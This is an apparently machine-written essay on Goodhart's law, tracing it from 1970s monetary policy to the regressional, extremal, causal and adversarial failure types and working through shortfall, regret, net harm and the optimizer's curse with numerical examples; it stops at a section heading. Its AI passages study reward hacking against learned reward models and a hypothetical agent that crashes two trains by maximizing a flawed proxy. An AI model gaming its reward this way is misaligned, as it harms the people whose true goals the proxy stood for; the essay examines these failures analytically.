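# Which kinds of Goodhart failure have bounded costs

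## The four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. A school that pays its teachers by exam results will probably get better results, but its pupils may not have learned more. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 with monetary policy in mind, and writers on education, management and medicine have since adopted it. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems by optimizing a score, which is usually a proxy for something they cannot write down exactly. AI researchers distinguish four mechanisms by which such a proxy fails. These may differ in how much damage they can do, since the losses from some might level off however hard anyone optimizes, while the losses from others might grow without limit.

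### From monetary policy to a general rule

In the late 1960s the International Monetary Fund, which was then supporting the pound, set ceilings on British credit. It calculated them from a demand-for-money function, an equation that uses incomes and interest rates to predict how much money people will want to hold. Goodhart, at the Bank of England, had to find out whether such an equation held for Britain, and it seemed to. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used his results as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending and relying on interest rates, which it did in 1971. By 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, was growing far faster than its equation predicted, though the equation for narrow money still worked well. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and Goodhart noticed that the equation almost always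 failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart stated his law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The remark is about a correlation that an authority tries to exploit. He explained the British case by saying that the banks, once free of the controls, competed for deposits by paying much better rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing the money again.

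The best-known version of the law is later and broader. In *'Improving ratings'*, a comment on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) drew on Keith Hoskin to state it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version covers nearly anything measured by a number. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to the benchmarks developers use to compare AI models. Goodhart returned to the subject in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which studies scoring models that learn from honest data and are then used on people who can alter their own data at a cost.

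In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark that wide use has perhaps made the term ambiguous, and they try to fix this by separating the mechanisms it covers.

### Goal, proxy and error

V is the goal, the quantity someone wants. U is the proxy, the quantity that person measures and optimizes instead. X is the error, so that U = V + X. For example, a basketball scout may want ability (V) but see only height (U). Both can be put on one scale, such as distance above the average, and a man who scores 5 for height and 2 for ability has an error of 3. Height can still be worth using as a proxy because taller men play better on average.

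The scout can use height in two ways. He can select the tallest applicants, which changes nobody's height or ability, or he can intervene by doing something to the players that raises their measured height. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection with a cutoff. A "regulator" who cannot see V admits every state of the world in which U is at least c, and a higher c means more optimization pressure. Selection alone can produce two of the four failures, the regressional and the extremal. Intervention changes which states exist, which makes causal failure possible.

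### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the four categories in December 2017, a few months before his paper with David Manheim. His running example was basketball, which MIRI repeated in *New paper*, its announcement of the joint work. Readers of the proposal added their own cases.

Regressional failure comes from selecting on a noisy measure. Because the proxy U is the sum of the goal V and an error X, selecting for high U selects for both high V and high X. Height, for example, is a noisy measure of basketball ability. A random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play decently but not well enough for the NBA, and the league's most valuable player when Garrabrant wrote was 6 feet 3 inches tall. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the error is normally distributed random noise, so an option with a large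 U will predictably have a V below its U. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean, and decision theorists call a close relative of it the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a team drafted on height alone. Anyone who expects the general trend between height and ability to hold as strongly for the drafted players will be predictably disappointed.

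Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 meters) tall. His height was due to a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A basketball scout who extended the ordinary trend between height and ability to Wadlow's height would have predicted a phenomenal player. This is an extremal failure, in which selection reaches a region where the proxy and goal no longer relate as they did in the ordinary cases where someone checked them. It can happen without tampering or bad measurement. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes to it. In model insufficiency, the true relationship was always more complicated than the model, as when a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve but misses the rest. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some value of U, so even a perfect fit to the ordinary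 range would mislead. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. Wadlow's case looks like a change of regime because his height had an unusual cause.

In causal failure, an intervention raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Suppose a college team reads that tall players win and puts all its players in high-heeled shoes. The shoes raise the players' measured height, the proxy, but make them run more slowly and hurt their feet. Body length affects both measured height and how well someone plays, and the shoes raise the measurement without changing the body. Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where such an intervention can act: on a shared cause of proxy and goal, on a link in the causal chain from goal to proxy, or directly on the proxy, as when a teacher changes the grades. They add that this failure can occur even if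 the regulator was right about everything beforehand. For example, someone may use an accurate model of a district's wind to site windmills, and enough windmills will slow the wind until the model no longer holds.

The last kind, adversarial failure, requires a second agent with a goal of its own, W. If that agent knows that someone selects on U, and if W and V compete for the same resources, it has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W. For example, aspiring professional basketball players lie about their height. A Stanford player named Collins told *The New York Times* in 2003 that he had asked the college's sports information officer to list him at 7 feet, and that he had been listed at that height ever since. Here the scout only selects, and the player intervenes. Campbell's law, on the corruption of social indicators, and the "cobra effect", in which a bounty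 on a pest produces more of it, both describe adversarial failure, as does Goodhart's own remark as most readers understand it.

The shoes and the lie have the same effect on the measured number but differ in who acts and why, so a single event can fit more than one category. Garrabrant said there were "at least" four, and *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts the causes differently. Recent writers on AI also use the four labels with different meanings. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies them to AI agents, defines extremal failure as occurring when more optimization past some threshold makes the true objective worse, so extremal failure is harmful by definition. The original definitions describe only how the link between U and V breaks and leave open how large the loss is.

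### The claim that one kind is benign

Garrabrant called the regressional kind "by far the most benign" of the four, but also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same thing. The 2018 paper also says that the effect "cannot be avoided", but does not describe it as the most benign.

His reason was practical. If noise is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet. It will fall short of its score, but on average it will still beat the options that scored lower. This doesn't hold for extremal failure. A scout who selects mildly for height gets good players, but one who selects for as much height as possible gets Wadlow. Something like this ranking is now in common use. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the taxonomy as separating "benign proxy drift" from optimization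 directed at the gap between proxy and goal.

Demski and Garrabrant order the failures differently, by when they appear as optimization grows stronger. They suggest that regressional failure tends to show up first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial failure. Later failures aren't necessarily more harmful, since they may stay small while an earlier one never stops growing.

The claim that only regressional Goodhart causes small losses could be wrong in two ways. First, regressional losses may not stay modest. The simple model that predicts modest losses assumes that the noise is normally distributed, which makes huge errors very rare, and that it is unrelated to the goal. Either assumption can fail for a real proxy. Second, causal, extremal and adversarial losses may not be inherently dangerous. Even if regressional losses are the mildest, it doesn't follow that the other three kinds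 are unbounded.

### Tails, distance and learned rewards

How often very large errors occur depends on the tail of their distribution, meaning the rate at which the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks as t grows. A light tail shrinks at least exponentially fast. In the normal distribution, which has a light tail, about 1 draw in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, 1 in 32,000 more than four, and 1 in 3.5 million more than five. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of exceeding t is 1/t². Then 1 draw in 100 exceeds 10, 1 in 400 exceeds 20, and 1 in 1,600 exceeds 40, so each doubling of t divides the chance by four, however large t is. Roughly speaking, adult heights are light-tailed and personal fortunes are heavy-tailed. Tails matter here because an extraordinary U has to come from an extraordinary V, an extraordinary X, or some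 of both, and which of these is most likely depends on how the two tails compare.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) measures optimization pressure by the fraction α of options kept when only those with the highest proxy values are selected. Pressure increases as α shrinks toward zero. Best-of-n selection is a common version of this. It draws n options at random from the reference distribution (the spread of options from which optimization starts), scores each with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one, which will typically come from around the top 1/n of the distribution by proxy value. A larger n means more pressure.

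Not every method of optimization works by drawing and discarding, so researchers also want a measure that applies to all of them. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far a new distribution P has moved from a reference distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

The divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome has become. It is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. If a system used to give a certain answer once in a hundred times and now always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The divergence depends only on probabilities, so a shift toward excellent answers has the same divergence as an equally large shift toward terrible ones.

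In best-of-n selection with no ties, an option that outscores a fraction q of the reference distribution becomes n·qⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winners, which equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly with n, from 1.4 nats for the best of 10 to 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

When developers train language models, the proxy is often itself a trained network. Developers have a model write two answers to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give every answer a score r. Developers usually model the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) and adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A lead of one point then corresponds to a 73 percent chance of being preferred,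 and a lead of two points to 88 percent.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. They can also skip this training and return the highest-scoring of n answers from the starting model. In both cases U is the reward model's score, V is the answer's true quality, and the starting model's answers form the reference distribution. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that such a system maximizes a model of human judgment, and the model can be wrong where the judgment would not be.

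The gap is hard to study because nobody can look up V for millions of answers. Experimenters instead use a gold reward, a stronger scorer that they treat as the true goal. They train a proxy reward model on preference labels from the gold reward, then optimize against the proxy while recording both scores. This lets them plot V, but only a synthetic version of it, and *The Veto Variable* points out that this weakens any inference from such an experiment to deployed systems.

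## What counts as a bounded cost

An experimenter who can plot V must still choose what to compare it with: the proxy's score, the best available option, or what would have happened without optimization. Each comparison gives a different cost, and one cost can grow without bound while another stays at zero.

### Shortfall, regret and net harm

Suppose someone uses a proxy to choose an option. Let U and V be the chosen option's proxy and goal values. V* is the highest goal value among the available options, and V₀ is the goal value to expect without any optimization, such as the average over the reference distribution. Then:

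- shortfall = U − V
- regret = V* − V
- net harm = V₀ − V, if this is positive (if it is negative, optimizing has produced a gain)

Because U = V + X, the shortfall is just the error X of the chosen option.

A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on disappointing decisions, gives an example in which shortfall, regret and net harm all differ. Ten boxes hold gold coins. One holds 50 and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but someone added the difference between two dice rolls to each of their labels, and one of those labels came out at 60. A person who takes the box with the highest label expects 60 coins and gets 45. The shortfall is 15 coins and the regret is 5. A box picked at random would have held 45.5 coins on average, so the net harm is half a coin.

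Net harm depends on the baseline. Someone whose alternative was to take no box is 45 coins better off. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares a trained system with the "base policy", the ordinary behavior on which the proxy and the goal were correlated. It counts a result as reward hacking only if the true reward is lower than under the base policy, since otherwise any mediocre result would qualify. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the state of the world before the AI acts as its baseline. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the best expected result available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes.

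Writers also use these words differently. The "Regret Gap" in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, is the gain in proxy reward minus a rescaled gain in true reward, so it is a kind of shortfall. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses "maximum regret" for the goal's best possible value minus an upper limit on its value, although this is the least regret that can occur.

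### A shortfall that grows without any net harm

Let U = V + X, where V and X are independent standard normal variables. Because V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of U on average. An option that scores U = 10 therefore has an expected V of 5, which is a shortfall of 5. For an option that scores 20, the shortfall is 10. In general it is U/2, which has no upper limit.

On average, optimization does no net harm at any level of pressure. The expected V is 0 without optimization, so choosing the option scored 10 gives an expected gain of 5. A single choice can still turn out worse than average, with a probability of about one in four for an option scored 1 and below one in a trillion for an option scored 10. The probability falls because the expected V rises with the score while the uncertainty about V stays the same size (a standard deviation of 0.71).

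Regret does grow, though more slowly than the shortfall. These are the expected values when someone takes the highest scorer of n options:

| n | Proxy value U | Goal value V | Best V available | Shortfall | Regret | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 | none |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.42 | none |

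So the cost of this proxy is unbounded if "cost" means shortfall or regret, and zero if it means net harm.

The growing shortfall may not matter much here. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that selection produces an expected shortfall even if every estimate is unbiased. They proposed correcting the estimates by Bayes' rule, which combines each one with prior knowledge of how values are spread. In the normal case the correction halves every score. This removes the expected shortfall but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the person takes the same option and gets the same V. The uncorrected shortfall hurts only people who relied on the score when making plans. With the coin boxes, the correction can change the choice, since it lowers the noisy 60 much more than the reliable 50.

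A shortfall can appear even when the choice causes no loss. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook case by Russell and Norvig in which every option has a true value of 0 and only the estimates vary. The average shortfall is about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with 3 options and about 2 with 30. Regret and net harm are zero because all the options are equally good.

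In selection, expected net harm can't exceed expected regret, because the best available option is on average at least as good as a random one. A limit on regret therefore also limits net harm, but the reverse isn't true. If the errors average zero, expected net harm also can't exceed the expected shortfall, because the top scorer's U is on average at least V₀.

### Three reasons a loss may stop growing

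A loss may level off because of how the goal and the error are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a simple case. V is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and X is independent of V and exponentially distributed, so each further unit of error is rarer by a constant factor. If the average error is 0.1, the options that score above 1 have an expected V of 0.90, and so do those that score above 5 or above 50. With many options, the best available V is close to 1, so regret levels off at about 0.1. The shortfall keeps growing, because U rises while expected V stays the same.

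A loss may instead have a cap because the goal has a worst possible value. If V can't fall below some minimum, net harm can't exceed V₀ minus that minimum. If the goal also has a maximum, regret has a cap too. In their analysis of language models, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume that the true reward and the reward model's score both lie between 0 and a constant R_max, so no cost can exceed R_max. Their regret compares the result with a reference policy of the analyst's choice, which need not be the best possible. Outcomes can still keep getting worse as optimization increases, even with such a cap. Huang and colleagues prove that the results of best-of-n selection can deteriorate once n passes a critical size.

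The third possible limit is on the optimization pressure. In the normal case the shortfall has no ceiling, but only about one option in 1.3 trillion scores 10 or more. A person who takes the best of 1,000 will typically see a shortfall of about 2.3 and can ignore the larger shortfalls at higher scores, as long as the number of options searched stays small. Developers can also limit the pressure deliberately, for example by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues have a theorem, which they call "Goldilocks' law", that under a mild condition even a proxy with very little information about the goal can bring a gain if the pressure on it is weak enough. They expect strong optimization of such a proxy to end in catastrophe.

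People who call a loss "bounded" often don't say whether it has leveled off or was only limited by a small optimization budget. The difference matters for prediction because only the second kind of loss will start growing again when optimizers get stronger.

### How a capped loss can still be a disaster

Cross and colleagues describe an AI agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. On a scale from 0, the worst imaginable outcome, to 1, the best, people give 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning only one, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. The agent's proxy matches these values for the first three outcomes but assigns 1 to the crash, so an agent that maximizes the proxy will crash the trains.

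No loss on this scale can exceed 1. The regret is 0.9, and the net harm compared with setting the switches at random is 0.5. These numbers are small only because of the units. A cap shows that the loss is finite, but whether the loss is tolerable depends on what the bottom of the scale represents. The cap also applies to each decision separately, so an agent that runs a thousand junctions can do a thousand times the damage.

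A result can also be catastrophic without being the worst possible. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the true reward always lies between −1 and 1, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which they set no higher than the starting value. Results much worse than the threshold may be possible. In other models, the lowest possible value matters more directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a neglected goal ends up below any given level only if its lowest possible value is low enough.

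### No, benign, weak and strong Goodhart

Another way to classify outcomes is by where the goal ends up in the limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider all options with a proxy value above a threshold m and let m rise toward the top of the proxy's range. Write Eₘ[V] for the average goal value of those options and Corrₘ(U, V) for the correlation between proxy and goal among them. V_max and V_min are the upper and lower ends of the goal's range, and either may be infinite. The four classes are:

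| Class | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum | Corrₘ(U, V) > 0 for every m above some m₀, and Eₘ[V] → V_max |
| Benign | The proxy stops being informative among top scorers, but the goal still rises to its maximum | Corrₘ(U, V) → 0, and Eₘ[V] → V_max |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum | For some l < V_max, Eₘ[V] < l for every m above some m₀ |
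| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Eₘ[V] → V_min |

The case with two standard normals is benign because the expected V rises without limit, even though the correlation between U and V is 0.71 over all options and only about 0.13 among those that score above 10. The classes overlap as written. The normal case also satisfies the condition for "no Goodhart", because its correlation shrinks toward zero but is always positive, and every strong case also satisfies the condition for "weak". The overlap disappears if "no Goodhart" requires that the correlation not shrink toward zero, and "weak" requires that the goal not fall to its minimum. The terms have these narrower meanings below.

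Even then, the weak class is very broad. It includes a goal that levels off at 99 percent of its maximum, one that returns to its unoptimized average, and one that ends just above its minimum. Only the last of these has to involve much net harm. Losses can be limited in the strong class too. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, V has an average of 1 and can't go below 0, so net harm approaches 1 but can't exceed it. Net harm grows without limit only when V_min is minus infinity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this "infinite Goodhart" and show that it can happen when the error depends on the goal.

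El-Mhamdi and Hoang had defined "weak" and "strong" differently a year earlier. They called the effect weak if the correlation among the top scorers is close to zero and strong if it is negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* follows them and calls the strong regime "actively harmful". But a negative correlation shows only that more selection lowers the goal from its current level, which may be far above the baseline. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong cases, V is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the error has a heavy tail. As selection gets stricter, the expected V first rises, then drops sharply, and ends at 0.5, its value with no selection. All the gains are lost, but there is no net harm, and the case is weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions.

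The later definition is more useful for judging costs because it describes where the goal ends up. From here on, "strong" means that the goal falls to its minimum, not that there is a negative correlation among top scorers. Cross and colleagues use "catastrophic" for a stricter version, in which the goal falls to its minimum under every optimizer and from every starting distribution.

The same questions apply to regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failure:

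| Question | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Does the shortfall keep growing as pressure rises? | U − V for the chosen option |
| Does regret keep growing, or does it level off? | V* − V |
| Can the goal end below its unoptimized value, and how far below? | V₀ − V, with the baseline stated |
| If a loss stops growing, what stops it? | The distributions, a worst possible goal value, or a limit on pressure |
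| Is the loss tolerable at its largest? | What the lowest reachable goal value stands for |
| Which class does the limit belong to? | Eₘ[V] and Corrₘ(U, V) as m rises |
| Which assumptions does the answer need? | The tails of V and X, their dependence, and who can change the options |

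## Regression to the mean when errors are well behaved

Garrabrant's claim that regressional failure is benign rests on a model that can be solved exactly. The goal V and the error X are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero and has the same spread for every option. In this model, selecting for high scores never does net harm on average, however strict the selection, and the option with the highest score always has the highest expected V. The second result is more fragile than the first because it fails once some scores are noisier than others.

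### How a high score splits into goal and error

Let μ be the average goal value of all the options. An option that scores u then has an expected goal value of

E[V | U = u] = μ + λ(u − μ), where λ = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

To see why, set μ to zero. An option can reach the score u with any goal value v, provided that its error is u − v. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

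exp[−v² / 2Var(V) − (u − v)² / 2Var(X)]

The exponent is quadratic in v, so the goal values of options that score u are normally distributed, with their mean at the peak of this expression. At the peak, v/Var(V) = (u − v)/Var(X), so the mean goal value and mean error are in proportion to their variances, which gives v = λu.

The goal value and the error share a high score because extreme values are so rare in a normal distribution that two fairly unusual values occur together far more often than one extreme value occurs alone. If both variances are 1, an option is about 72 billion times as likely to reach a score of 10 with a goal value of 5 and an error of 5 as with a goal value of 10 and no error.

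The fraction λ has different names in different fields. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which deals with noisy judgments, calls it the reliability of a score, meaning the share of the score's variance that reflects true quality. Animal breeders call it heritability, and their "breeder's equation" is the same identity. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies that equation to AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well. If λ is 0.3 and a system picks a change that measured 10 points better than the average proposal, the change is really about 3 points better than average.

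Since λ is positive, each additional point of the score U raises the expected value of the goal V by λ points, at the top of the range as well as in the middle. This kind of noise makes selection less efficient but can't reverse its effect, although rare large errors or errors related to the goal can.

### The best of n options

The gain from a search depends on how far the best of n draws usually lies above the average. Write mₙ for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral, which for the maximum becomes

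mₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. For quick checks, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which works up to n = 100 million. Both methods give 3.24 for n = 1,000. For n = 1,000,000 the integral gives 4.86 and the formula 4.87.

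The highest V among n options is on average mₙ standard deviations above the mean. The highest U is also on average mₙ of its own standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by λ gives the top scorer's expected V, which is √λ · mₙ standard deviations of V above the mean. So for any n, the top scorer achieves on average a fraction √λ of the best available gain, where √λ is also the correlation between U and V.

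When true value and proxy error are independent and normal with equal variances, choosing the option with the highest proxy score achieves √½, or about 71 percent, of the best possible expected gain over an average option. Regret is the other 29 percent. It is proportional to mₙ, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, so it has no ceiling but grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n). Doubling the regret of a search through 1,000 options would require searching more than ten billion.

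Expected net harm stays at zero, and the winner becomes less likely to have a below-average V as the search grows. With equal variances, the probability is exactly 1/(n + 1) for a search over n candidates, or about one in a thousand when n is 1,000.

Noisier proxies waste more of the search. These are the expected results for the best of 1,000 options when V has a standard deviation of 1:

| Standard deviation of error | λ | Winner's U | Winner's V | Share of best available V | Regret |
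|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 89% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 71% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 45% | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 32.58 | 0.32 | 10% | 2.92 |

In the last row, the score is almost pure noise. The winner's score is about a hundred times its expected V, but choosing the winner is still slightly better than choosing at random.

### Why the tails come apart

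The top scorer falls short of the best available V because it usually isn't the best option. Lewis (2014) discusses this pattern in *Why the tails come apart*. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record are good, but they weren't the best players of their time. Lewis shows that the pattern appears even without a trade-off, such as too much power hurting the rest of a player's game. He thinks such trade-offs are common but doubts that there is one behind every case.

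His explanation starts from a scatter plot of two correlated quantities. The points form a rough ellipse, and a tilted ellipse has no sharp corner, so its rightmost point isn't its highest point. Plotting V on the horizontal axis and X on the vertical makes this precise. For 1,000 options with equal variances, the cloud is round and its edge is about 3.24 from the center in every direction. The option with the highest V is at the right-hand edge, where X is near zero. U is the sum of V and X, so it rises fastest along the diagonal, and the option with the highest U is typically at the edge in that direction, where V and X are both about 2.29.

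The diagonal is at 45 degrees to the V axis, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71, which is the share of V that the winner keeps. In general, the cosine of the angle between proxy and goal equals their correlation. Lewis mistakenly equates it with R-squared, the square of the correlation. At 60 degrees the correlation is 0.5, so someone four standard deviations above average on the proxy will on average be two above on the goal.

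Lewis also explains the effect by counting people. Suppose wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. People four standard deviations above average in intelligence are richer on average than people at three. But about 43 times as many people exceed three as exceed four, and some people in that larger group will also be very conscientious. Someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence and two in conscientiousness will be richer than someone four above in intelligence but only average in conscientiousness. A reader of the essay estimated that the ten best basketball players among the 1,000 tallest young Americans would be about as good as the ten best among the next 100,000.

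The chance of finding the best option falls as the search grows. With two options, and equal variances for value and error, the higher scorer is the better one three times in four. As the number of options grows, the chance that the top scorer is also the best tends to zero unless score and value are perfectly correlated. With equal variances, the top scorer still has 71 percent of the best available value, because the options that beat it are only somewhat better. Lewis advises being less confident in the top-rated option but still choosing it, because some lower-rated option is probably better but nobody knows which.

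### A correlation that vanishes while selection still pays

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal and the error are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal falls very slowly as selection narrows to the top scorers. If ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal, the correlation within the top fraction α is roughly 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))) when α is small. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all options, 0.30 in the top 1 percent and 0.19 in the top millionth. Halving that last figure would require keeping only about one option in 10²⁴.

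The average V in those same groups rises from 0 to 1.88 to 3.50, so the falling correlation does not mean that the proxy has failed. The correlation falls because the top scorers have nearly the same U. In the top millionth, the standard deviation of U is only 0.27, compared with 1.41 over all options, while the standard deviation of V is still about 0.72. Differences in U within the group are therefore too small to explain much of the variation in V. Each extra point of U still adds half a point of V on average, as it does over all options.

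A basketball club may therefore find almost no relation between height and performance among its own players. If they were selected partly for being tall, the club would be wrong to conclude that it should stop considering height. The correlation among players already selected shows how well the proxy can rank them, but it is little evidence of whether the club was right to use the proxy to select them.

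### The optimizer's curse and its correction

The winner's score exceeds its expected V by (1 − λ) times its lead over the average. This shortfall is the optimizer's curse. It is largest when the options are equally good, because the errors alone then decide the winner. For three such options, it averages 0.85 standard deviations. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) give a shortfall of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 when they are two apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33 percent when the options are equally good to 73, 92 and 98 percent at these three spacings. The original paper had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 for the shortfall at one standard deviation apart.

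The Bayesian correction replaces each estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and a prior guess, with weight λ on the estimate. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal applies this to simulated charities whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50, λ is 0.8, so with a prior guess of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. The charity with the highest estimate out of 30 typically saves about 50 fewer lives than estimated, but after the correction, overestimates and underestimates are equally common.

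Outside a simulation, we have to estimate λ, and the scores alone give only the sum of the two variances. One can score the same options twice, and if the two sets of errors are independent, the correlation between the scores equals λ. But an error that recurs both times, such as a shared false assumption, looks like true quality in this test, so the estimate of λ is too high and the correction too small. Practitioners sometimes use judgment instead. The charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programs by 0.13, according to titotal, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment.

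### When some scores are noisier than others

The correction is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if λ is the same for every option. It can reorder the options if their error variances differ, which is the case Smith and Winkler had in mind. Suppose that V has a standard normal distribution. An option that scores 6 with an error variance of 9 has a λ of 1/10, so its expected V is 0.6. An option that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has a λ of 1/2, so its expected V is 1.5, which makes it the better choice despite its lower score.

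Searching through many options makes regression to the mean worse, because the noisiest estimates supply most of the extreme scores. titotal ran ten thousand simulations with 15 "grounded" charities, whose errors had a standard deviation of 50, and 15 "speculative" ones, whose errors had a standard deviation of 200. The true effects had the same distribution in both groups. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, and about 70 percent of the time the best-looking grounded charity would have been the better choice. A donor who ignored the speculative group saved nearly twice as many lives as one who took the highest estimate. When titotal corrected the estimates by multiplying grounded ones by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, the choice between the top charities in each group was right about 75 percent of the time.

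Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they compare prompts on test sets of different sizes. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts automatically, computes a separate λ for each candidate from the standard error of its measurement. A precisely measured candidate keeps nearly all of its apparent gain, while one with a noisy measurement loses most of it. In the deployment data, the noise was larger than the spread of true effects, so the correction moved the measured gains more than halfway back to the average.

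Taking the highest raw score is therefore bad advice when reliability varies, but it results in regret rather than net harm. A higher score can only make an option more likely to win, and it is also a sign of higher V, so the winner is still better than average in expectation. This argument assumes that the noisy options are as good on average as the reliable ones. In the coin-box example, the nine noisy boxes were also the poorer ones, which is why the person who chose the highest label ended up slightly worse off than someone who picked at random.

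### When the decision depends on the size of the benefit

Someone who has to take one of the options anyway needs only a ranking. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, points out that regret depends only on which treatment the experimenter picks, not on the estimate for that treatment. Someone deciding whether to act at all also needs the estimate, because they have to compare it with a cost or with the status quo.

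In the earlier example with equal variances, the best of 1,000 options scores 4.58 and has an expected V of 2.29. If it costs 3 to adopt, you would expect a profit of 1.58 judging by the score, but the expected result is a loss of 0.71. An expected loss looks like a profit at any cost between 2.29 and 4.58, or between 3.44 and 6.88 for the best of a million. The worst expected loss equals the shortfall, which has no upper limit. So even in this mild model, net harm can grow without bound if people pay for options according to their uncorrected scores.

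Regression to the mean occurs in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, the company with the highest estimate tends to win. If it bids its full estimate, it loses the amount by which it overestimated. With ten bidders, the winner overestimates by 1.54 standard deviations on average. According to *Decision System Engineering*, a bidder with a perfect estimate wins such an auction only if all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

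An AI system that tests changes to itself relies on a noisy measurement each time it accepts one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a harmful change with a true effect of −1, measured with noise of standard deviation 1. The change passes a test for improvement about 16 percent of the time, and when it passes, its measured effect averages about +0.5.

The quality of the proposals determines whether a series of such decisions does damage. Suppose that the proposals have an average effect of −1, and that the true effects and the noise each have a variance of 1. A system that accepts every change with a positive measurement will accept about one in four, and each accepted change will lower its performance by 0.08 on average. By the regression identity, a change has a positive expected effect only if it measures above +1. Changes above that threshold each improve performance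 by 0.32 on average.

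## When rare large errors or errors tied to the goal defeat selection

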